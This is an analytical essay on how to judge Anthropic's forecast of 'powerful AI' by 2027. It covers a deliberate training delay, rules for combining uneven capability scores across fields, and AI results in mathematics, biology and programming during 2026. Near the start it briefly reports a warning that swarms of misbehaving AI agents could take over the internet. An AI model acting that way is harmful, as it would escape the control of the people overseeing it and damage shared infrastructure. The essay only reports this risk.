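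Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This could justify raising the probability again or making the date earlier. He did not give a new date for powerful AI with this claim, but warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

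One of Amodei's earlier predictions shows how a scorer might record a late success. In 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, by September at the latest. In November 2025 Greenblatt concluded that this hadn't happened, though he found the situation somewhat complicated. In January 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei never specified whose code he meant, but for Anthropic's own code the prediction seems to have come true about four months late. A scorer should mark it as a miss on the date and note that the event followed soon afterwards.

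Anthropic could handle a revised date for powerful AI in the same way, by announcing the revision and explaining what it had learned since 2025. Replacing the old date without saying so would hide a miss. Greenblatt thinks it is very important that the forecast's supporters admit it if they turn out to be wrong. He would also have had more sympathy for them if they had predicted what AI could do by early or mid-2026, because everyone could then have checked their view of AI progress before the final deadline.

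### If Anthropic slows down on purpose

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, will now start in January instead of November (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic delayed it mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft and to improve the model's alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will wait longer if necessary.

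Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He gives no new date for powerful AI in his case for slowing down. He writes that AI can't yet build its own successors without any human intervention or understanding, but may be able to "in the near future".

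Suppose that the first system to qualify as powerful AI finishes training on August 1, 2027, and that Anthropic says it would have been ready in June if the company hadn't delayed it as a precaution. Judged by the calendar, the web post's forecast would be false. Anthropic could reply that it was predicting how fast the technology would develop, and that it shouldn't lose credit for being careful. This reply has some merit, since nobody should want an AI company to rush to make its own forecast come true.

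Anthropic expected powerful AI to emerge by a certain time, and such a forecast has to allow for anything that might cause a delay, from a shortage of chips to concerns about safety. If forecasters could delay the event themselves and then excuse the miss, they could never be wrong. Anthropic also didn't limit the forecast to its own models. Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, another company might well build powerful AI first.

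The delay also appears too short to excuse missing the forecast's date by much. The AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, published estimates a day after the essay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the six-week delay, so most of that time isn't lost.

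The waiting period would matter more. In Lifland's model, Anthropic keeping to a 14-day wait while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Greenblatt places powerful AI roughly halfway between two similar milestones, which would suggest a delay of around three weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These delays are medians with a wide spread, and they don't imply any particular arrival date.

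Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers carry on with the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Because the forecasting model is the same, these figures don't independently confirm Lifland's. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion without that model. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

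The delay could therefore explain a miss of a few days in July 2027, and perhaps of a few weeks if the waiting period continues. Even if all six weeks counted, the deadline would move only from June 30 to August 11, so the delay could not explain a miss of a year.

A real slowdown agreed to by governments or the whole industry would be different. In September Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risks. Gould and Bostock think his current proposals wouldn't achieve that, but an agreement that did could easily push powerful AI past the end of 2027. The forecast would then still be false as written, but the miss would be weak evidence of whether Anthropic had judged the technology correctly. A scorer could record the miss and publish an estimate of the slowdown's effect beside it, preferably one made by outsiders before the deadline, as Lifland did.

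Anthropic has also paused some model launches, as Lotz reports. A pause delays a system's release but doesn't change when it was built, so outsiders might learn only months after the deadline that the forecast had come true.

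## What "most relevant fields" can mean when abilities are uneven

Amodei's 2024 definition requires powerful AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields". The phrase can mean a majority of the relevant fields, which would allow the system to fall short in some, or the fields that matter most, in which case the system presumably has to be smarter in all of them. The first reading is more natural, since a writer who meant the second would normally have written "the most relevant fields". Anthropic's 2025 phrase, "most disciplines", can only mean a majority.

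Either way, someone has to decide which fields are relevant. Amodei lists biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing and adds "etc.", without saying what the fields should be relevant to. Much of the essay is about biology and medicine, so those might count for more. It also deals with poverty and government, which would bring in economics and political science. His alternative name for powerful AI, "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", seems to leave out writing, which is on his list.

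If AI ability were even across fields, these different readings would nearly always give the same answer. People who do well at one broad kind of mental task tend to do well at others, as Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. If the same were true of AI, a system that surpassed laureates in mathematics would probably surpass them in biology too.

### Uneven capability profiles

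An AI system has an uneven capability profile if it is far above human experts at some tasks and below them at others. Researchers often call this "jaggedness", after the "jagged frontier" that Ethan Mollick and his colleagues described in 2023. Mollick recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they wanted a name for how AI did some work extremely well and other work extremely badly, with little relation to how hard the work seemed to people. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* notes that the best models of 2024 answered about half the questions on a PhD-level test but had trouble saying whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

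Psychologists' tests show the same pattern. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports how older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored on parts of a standard adult intelligence test. The models generally scored above the 98th percentile of people in verbal comprehension and working memory. In perceptual reasoning, which uses puzzles with shapes and pictures, all but one scored below the 1st percentile. The researchers then wrote a harder test of 428 questions to track progress in later models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the gains were uneven. Two subtests posed the same kind of algebra about balanced scales, one in words and one in pictures, and models improved much faster on the word version.

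*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found broadly similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses in all the systems it covered. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest.

Researchers can't yet predict where a system's weak spots will be. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that, in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the system carries them out. Good results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence of how a system would do in an untested field, so the fields covered by Amodei's "etc." would need their own tests.

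*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. It expresses each of the model's scores as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and defines the jaggedness index as the spread of those numbers. In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.50. The index fell to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics. The example uses only two tests, so it illustrates the method but doesn't establish a trend.

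The index can't show whether a system has enough breadth, because it is zero both for a model that is equally bad at everything and for one that is equally brilliant at everything. A judge also needs the system's level in each field and a rule for combining those levels.

### Five readings of the clause

Suppose that specialists in each field compare the system's work with that of a laureate-level rival, without knowing which is which. To pass in a field, the system must win more than 50% of the comparisons. The clause then has at least five readings:

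- Simple majority: the system passes in more than half of the relevant fields.
- Every named field: it passes in each of the five fields that Amodei lists.
- Weighted average: each field gets a weight, the weights add up to 100%, and the weighted average of the system's scores exceeds 50%.
- Geometric mean: the scores, multiplied together, have an nth root above 50%, where n is the number of fields.
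- Weakest field: the lowest score in any relevant field exceeds 50%.

The geometric mean depends more on low scores than an ordinary average does, and a single zero makes it zero. The weakest-field rule gives the same verdict as requiring a pass in every field if both use the same fields. It can be stricter here because it also covers relevant fields that Amodei doesn't name.

In an invented example, experts prefer a system's work to the rival's in 90% of comparisons in mathematics, 80% in programming, 55% in biology, 45% in engineering and 30% in writing. The table shows the verdicts when every field has equal weight, first for these five fields and then with engineering split into three branches, such as civil, electrical and chemical, at 45% each.

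| Reading | Five fields | Verdict | Engineering split in three | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 of 5 | pass | 3 of 7 | fail |
| Every named field | 3 of 5 | fail | 3 of 7 | fail |
| Average | 60% | pass | 56% | pass |
| Geometric mean | 56% | pass | 52% | pass |
| Weakest field | 30% | fail | 30% | fail |

The split doesn't change the system, but it no longer wins in a majority of fields. Splitting writing into novels, journalism and poetry at 30% each would hurt its results more, lowering the average to 51% and the geometric mean to a failing 47%. Someone who wanted the system to pass could instead split mathematics, so that it would win in 5 of 7 fields.

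There is no natural list of fields to use. Morris and colleagues note that psychologists' lists of mental abilities have about ten to twenty main categories, while a US database of occupations has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The rules could use an existing classification of academic disciplines, as long as someone picks it before the tests begin.

A simple majority of fields also doesn't account for the size of each win or loss. With five fields, a system that won 51% of comparisons in three and 5% in the other two would pass with an average of 33%, while one that won 95% in two and 45% in the other three would fail with an average of 65%.

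The hypothetical system has a majority only because of its 55% in biology. With 100 comparisons, the specialists could not distinguish that result from a tie, and they would need nearly 400 to be reasonably sure that the system was ahead. The average is less fragile, because engineering and writing would together need more than two-thirds of the weight to bring it below 50%.

If "most relevant fields" means the fields that matter most, the result depends on which fields those are. The system easily surpasses its rivals in mathematics and programming, but in biology and engineering, the fields closest to Amodei's hopes for medicine, its average is exactly 50%, which is not enough to meet the criterion.

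Anthropic's 2025 list leaves out writing. Under that list, the system wins in three of the four named fields if its programming score carries over to computer science. It would pass in all four if 45% counted as a match.

All five readings set a standard that no single person could meet, because they compare the system with a different specialist in each field. A laureate in medicine, for example, would probably do worse than the hypothetical system in both mathematics and programming. But this standard fits Amodei's image of a country of geniuses, which would presumably include specialists too.

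People may choose a rule based on what they already believe. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice seems closely tied to their overall view of AI's capabilities. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can choose one that gives the verdict they want. Publishing the score for each field would at least let readers apply their own rule. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, similarly advises companies that sell AI to report performance by type of task, so that each customer can weight the results to suit its own work.

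### Unevenness inside a field

The 55% figure for biology has a similar problem. A biologist chooses a problem, designs experiments and judges what the results mean. Suppose the system wins 75% of comparisons in designing experiments, 70% in judging results and only 20% in choosing problems. The average is 55%, but the geometric mean is about 47%. If the rules used a geometric mean inside each field, the system would fall below half in biology and would no longer lead in a majority of fields.

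In his essay, Amodei favours a demanding standard within biology. He writes that the right way to think of AI is as a virtual biologist "who performs all the tasks biologists do", including inventing new methods. A system that designed excellent experiments but chose unimportant questions would not fit that description.

AI ability can also vary between topics within a science. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) studies how models' ability to answer open-ended questions varies between sub-domains of six scientific domains. A biology score could therefore depend on how many questions were about genetics and how many about ecology.

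The specialists could compare whole projects, from the choice of a question to the final paper, instead of weighting the separate skills. A poorly chosen question would then lower the value of the result, as it does for human scientists. But such comparisons take months, and the specialists would have to sample projects from across the field. Automation tests do not need the clause, because they measure whether AI could do a given body of work.

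### The "most capable humans" requirement

The word "most" allows the system to have weaknesses in some intellectual fields. But the next item in the 2024 definition requires it to surpass the most capable humans at everything a remote worker does, which apparently allows no weaknesses in remote work.

The two requirements also overlap. Directing experiments is a large part of a senior biologist's job, and writing is a large part of almost any remote job. Under a literal reading of the 2024 text, the system may be worse than a laureate at biology but must direct experiments better than anyone alive. The hypothetical system loses most comparisons in writing, so it would probably fail this requirement even though it wins in a majority of fields.

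One way to reconcile the two is to read skill with interfaces as skill in operating them, such as finding the right menu or keeping up with a video call, and to judge the quality of the experiment or the prose under the intelligence property. "Most" would then allow the system to fall short in some fields. But Amodei writes that the system does these tasks "with, again," a skill above the most capable humans, as if he were repeating the standard he had just set. If so, he meant "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" as shorthand for better than everyone.

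A literal test would also be hard to run. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) considered requiring AI to equal the best person in a human sample, but they used the 99th percentile in their example because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Measuring the best person in the world would be even harder. The 2025 list doesn't require AI to match the best person, so its "most disciplines" can keep its ordinary meaning.

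### How published measures combine scores

Researchers who try to measure progress towards AGI have to combine scores from different domains too. The best-known proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It splits human cognition into ten domains, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

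Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would get nine points for speed, and he doubts that such a system could be called generally intelligent.

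Fourati would replace the average with a family of means that differ in how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. For scores x₁ to xₙ, the mean with exponent p is

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati rejects the lowest score as a practical measure because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. His own measure averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

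| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Hypothetical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% | 60% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% | 56% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The figures for the GPT models are shares of human-level proficiency, while those for the hypothetical system are shares of comparisons won, so only the pattern down each column is comparable. (Fourati's inputs give GPT-5 an average of 58%, not 57%.) GPT-5 and the hypothetical system have nearly the same average, but GPT-5 does far worse under the stricter rules because it scores zero for memory storage. Fourati simulated a successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. This would raise the average by three points and the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

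GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% is partly arbitrary. One of its scores is zero, which would make the mean zero, so Fourati replaces that score with one millionth. Had he used one hundredth, the mean would have been about 39%. Any rule that is sensitive to weak domains needs good measurements near the bottom of the scale, where a test may not distinguish between no ability and very little.

He finds the same effect within the domains. GPT-5 scores 70% on reasoning with a weighted arithmetic mean of its subskills but 19% with a weighted geometric mean, because it scores zero on working out an unstated rule from feedback.

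The weights can matter as much as the formula. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a generality score that gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability and divides the other half among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system with perfect reasoning and no sensory or motor ability would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, so lacking them would not lower a system's score on their scale.

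Some researchers don't combine scores into a total. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties alongside a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Their examples of strong profiles are a system above the human median in all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile in all ten. Morris and colleagues likewise treat the level of AGI as a minimum, which a system may exceed in some abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 don't qualify as AGI under the Hendrycks definition, because that definition requires parity with a well-educated adult in all domains.

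The choice of average does not affect the Hendrycks threshold. A system counts as AGI only at 100%, and since no domain can score above its maximum, the average reaches 100% only when every domain does. This holds for all of Fourati's means, though they can give different scores to a system below the threshold. Under Amodei's clause, a system can do much better than a laureate in one field and worse in another, so whether it qualifies can depend on the rule for combining fields.

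These measures don't fit the clause directly because they compare AI with ordinary or well-educated adults, not laureates, and most divide the mind into abilities such as memory and reasoning, not fields such as biology. Their all-domain rules are also stricter than the clause, which says only "most". But they show that a judge who reported only an average would leave out how uneven the AI's abilities are.

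### Whether a weak field limits the rest

The case for a strict reading is that a system's weakest necessary skill can limit everything it does. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose worst parts limit its total power. *O-Ring Automation*, an economics paper by Gans and Goldfarb, applies a version of this argument to production. In its model, a product requires many tasks, and its overall quality is found by multiplying together the quality of each task. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

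If nine of ten tasks are done perfectly and the tenth is done at 30% quality, the product has a quality of 30%, although the average across tasks is 93%. If all ten are done at 90%, the product has a quality of about 35%. A system with nine perfect skills and one poor one is therefore slightly less useful for this product than one that is good at everything.

The argument applies only to skills that the work requires. Designing a new drug may need biology, chemistry, mathematics and programming. A serious weakness in any of these could ruin the project, but an inability to write a good novel would not. The argument therefore supports a strict standard for skills within a field and for fields that a project combines, but not a requirement to win in all fields.

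The main reply is that people or tools can fill the gaps. Amodei's definition allows several interacting models, which could have different strengths. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", in which specialised agents working together have abilities that none of them has alone. Human help can also be more effective than it first appears. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, workers who hand some tasks to machines have more time for the remaining tasks and do them better.

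Researchers disagree about whether tools should count towards a system's ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current systems use "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text each time, but they argue that this becomes impractical for tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is how people use it, though they admit that this is a little like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Their approach suits Amodei's definition better, because the definition mostly concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it. Testing the system on week-long tasks would still reveal whether its tools fail on them.

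Human help is harder to reconcile with the definition, which requires a system that works on its own and asks only for clarification. It would also be scarce at the scale Amodei describes. The 2024 definition implies the work of at least 20 million people, and if 1% of that work needed a human, 200,000 people would have to do it full time. Jones and Tonetti find a similar limit in a model of the whole economy, where the remaining human tasks limit output even after machines have taken over most others. They project that automation will make output in 2040 only 4% higher than if growth had not accelerated, but they call their numbers very preliminary and used ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks become automated.

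The position of the weak steps matters as well as their number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI does less of a job when the steps it could handle are scattered among steps it can't. If the hypothetical system were bad only at choosing biological problems, a scientist could choose one and leave the system to work on it for a month. But if it misjudged one result in five, someone would have to check its work throughout the project.

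A fair reading of the clause would therefore require the system to win in a majority of fields, as the text says, and to carry out whole projects in the fields it is credited with. It could use other AI models and software, which would count as part of the system, but it could get help from people only by asking the occasional question, as a smart employee would.

### How long the unevenness may last

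If AI's weak spots disappear quickly, the choice between the readings will matter for only a few months. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the scaling laws apply to almost every mental skill that researchers can measure. If the trend continues, he expects AI to surpass people at practically everything within a few years. Toner describes a related argument that once AI can automate AI research, it can fix whatever it is still bad at. She doesn't dismiss this, but suspects that large gaps will remain for some time even as AI keeps improving.

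Toner gives several reasons. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, but there is no quick way to check a business strategy. Some work depends on context that is hard to put into text, including which colleague to ask and which official document is out of date. In other work, opponents try to make the system fail. And some jobs that look purely mental rely on physical experience. An adviser to a chemistry laboratory could work by video call, but she finds it hard to imagine an AI system doing this well without a senior scientist's decades of hands-on tinkering.

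Her reasons suggest an order for the five fields Amodei names. Results are easiest to check in mathematics and programming. Novels can't be checked against an answer key, and much of the work in biology and engineering takes place in laboratories and workshops. A system could therefore be far ahead of the laureates in mathematics and programming while the other three fields were still in doubt. It would need to surpass them in one of those three as well to lead in a majority of the fields.

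## How the named fields stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that generations of mathematicians could not. Many Nobel Prize winners are known for one great discovery, but a single success is weaker evidence of an AI system's ability, because a company can run a model on thousands of problems and announce only the ones it solves. To judge whether the model reliably does better than a laureate, outsiders need to know how often it failed, how much people helped it and how leading specialists would have done on the same work. They know a good deal of this for mathematics but much less for the other fields that Amodei and Anthropic name.

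### Mathematics and the theory of computing

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved it. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

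In a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had two ideas that worked together in a much simpler setting, and that he steered the search towards a comparable setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is based on an older argument about a related problem, which depends on counting the same thing several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of that step, so the proof imitates it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum of length X, and Alpöge expects that detail by itself to astonish other mathematicians.

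Claude supplied decisive steps in a proof of the highest importance, but an expert chose the direction, so it is unclear whether Claude could have found the proof alone.

The result is more convincing because the Riemann hypothesis was the problem that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people could reasonably wonder whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to suit it. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in 2035.

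The Clay Mathematics Institute, which has offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000, hasn't decided whether to pay. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute's president says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". A judge of Anthropic's forecast could likewise face an undisputed event that the rules don't cover.

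Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released solutions to two open problems in linear programming, the task of finding the best solution that satisfies a list of linear constraints. The researcher Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The constraints describe a many-sided shape, usually in many dimensions, and the simplex method looks for the best solution by moving along the shape's edges from corner to corner.

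In the early days of the subject, Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a shape with n faces in d dimensions are at most n − d edges apart. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a counterexample in which the distance was 1.05 times that. Mathematicians then asked whether the distance always stays below some polynomial in n and d. Huiberts writes that most of them wouldn't have bet either way. OpenAI's model proved that no such polynomial exists. The other problem concerned running time. Methods such as the ellipsoid algorithm need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. OpenAI's model found an efficient method whose number of steps doesn't grow with the number of digits.

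Huiberts thinks the Hirsch result has little practical relevance. The smallest shape in the construction apparently has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and the software companies use doesn't move strictly from corner to corner.

On November 23 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for another old problem, finding the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. They credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Until recently, mathematicians usually had the ideas and used computers to check them.

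These are all individual successes. A release on October 6 gives a much better idea of how often a model succeeds. OpenAI published 722 papers, all produced by an internal model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and solve special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% and completely solved about 6%. OpenAI had published ten results in August without disclosing how many attempts had failed, as Willison (2026) noted.

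The 6% success rate is on problems that nobody had solved before. A top mathematician who spent an afternoon on each would probably solve almost none. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. At that rate, all 372 would have taken about 1,100 hours, a little over half a person's working year, not counting the failed attempts.

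Leech and colleagues judge that at least three of the results are at the level of the Fields Medal, mathematics' closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. One is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is that the interesting points where a certain function equals zero all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. OpenAI's model showed that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Leech and colleagues suspect that this result took far more than three hours, since OpenAI says it didn't come from the standard procedure.

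The model also makes mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10 another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. Mistakes can spread when papers build on each other. For example, the solution to one famous problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results in the release. But 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, which rules out this kind of mistake.

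There is also a philosophical objection. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it has to give them insight. No human has read through the whole Riemann proof, as McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes*. He quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The objection matters to anyone who wants AI to advance human understanding, but it has little bearing on the forecast. Amodei's definition asks for a system that can prove unsolved theorems, and doesn't require the proofs to be enlightening. Nor are all of them opaque. Human experts have worked through the weaker Riemann result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026)

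A stronger reservation is that people chose the open problems. A great mathematician also decides which questions are worth asking and invents the concepts that others use to answer them. There is no comparable evidence about how well AI invents such concepts.

With that reservation, mathematics is the clearest pass. Kalai (2026) reports major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026), another mathematician, expects people to look back on November as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in the subject. The change was quick. Early in the year, eleven leading mathematicians had set AI ten unpublished problems from their own research, and an internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved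 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

The 2025 list includes computer science, whose theoretical half resembles mathematics. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results on the theory of computing from the October release. They include the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a faster way of multiplying large tables of numbers. OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean proof could have flaws. But computer science also covers operating systems, networks, chips and the ways people use them, and proving theorems is little evidence that an AI system can design any of these. AI passes in theoretical computer science and probably in the discipline as a whole.

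### Biology

The best-known biological result of 2026 is much harder to assess than the proofs. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched more than 200,000 DNA sequences in 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers then confirmed the finding in the laboratory (Kanchwala, *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*). One agent had spotted a pattern of repeats in the DNA by eye (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

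Anthropic writes in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude worked "with only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. In October CNN reported a challenge from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told the New York Times in September that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

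Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the instructions that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents, but none of the possible answers would put Claude above a laureate. If the Copenhagen work reached the agents, the agents discovered little. If Anthropic's scientists guided the search closely, the scientists deserve much of the credit. If Claude found the system on its own, a university team had still found it first. This last possibility would support Claude's case under the 2025 list, which only requires matching a laureate, though one discovery is weak evidence of that.

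The history of CRISPR also shows how much work would remain. Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987. Others took about two decades to show that the repeats belong to an immune system, and in 2020 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for turning that system into a tool for editing genes. Claude's discovery corresponds to the first of these steps, because as of early October nobody knew what the new enzymes do.

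Drug trials may look like a more objective test, because regulators set the rules and the results depend on whether patients improve. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) mentions largely AI-designed drugs already in trials, as well as viruses that researchers have used AI to design from scratch. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take three to four years if all goes well.

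That is later than any of the forecast's possible deadlines. The trial will also be better evidence about the AI tools Insilico used to design the drug several years ago than about the models of 2026. And it can't separate the software's contribution from the judgment of the chemists who chose among its suggestions.

A single approval would also be weak evidence of reliability. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved, so a company with ten ordinary candidates could expect one success without any help from AI. If AI doubled that rate, researchers would need about 200 AI-designed drugs and 200 others to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the result would cover only one branch of applied biology and would not show whether AI asks better questions than a Nobel laureate.

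In biology, AI has one striking result, but its importance is unknown and its origin is disputed. No public test has compared leading biologists and an AI system on the same research problems. There is too little evidence to reach a verdict either way.

### Programming

AI companies know more about programming than about any other field, because they use their own models for it every day. Clark told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that AI systems were more capable and efficient than the vast majority of the world's software engineers. He added that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

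Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and has an interest in the claim, but even if it is right, it falls short of Amodei's standard. If the world has 25 million software engineers, a system that is better than 99% of them is still worse than 250,000 of them. The amount of code is also a poor measure of skill, since good programmers often solve a problem by writing less of it.

AI had reached the top level on short programming problems by 2025. At that year's world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the leading competition for university students, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, while the best student team solved 11. But contestants finish each problem within hours, and an automatic judge tells them at once whether the answer is right. Amodei asks for difficult codebases written from scratch, which involve thousands of decisions that affect one another.

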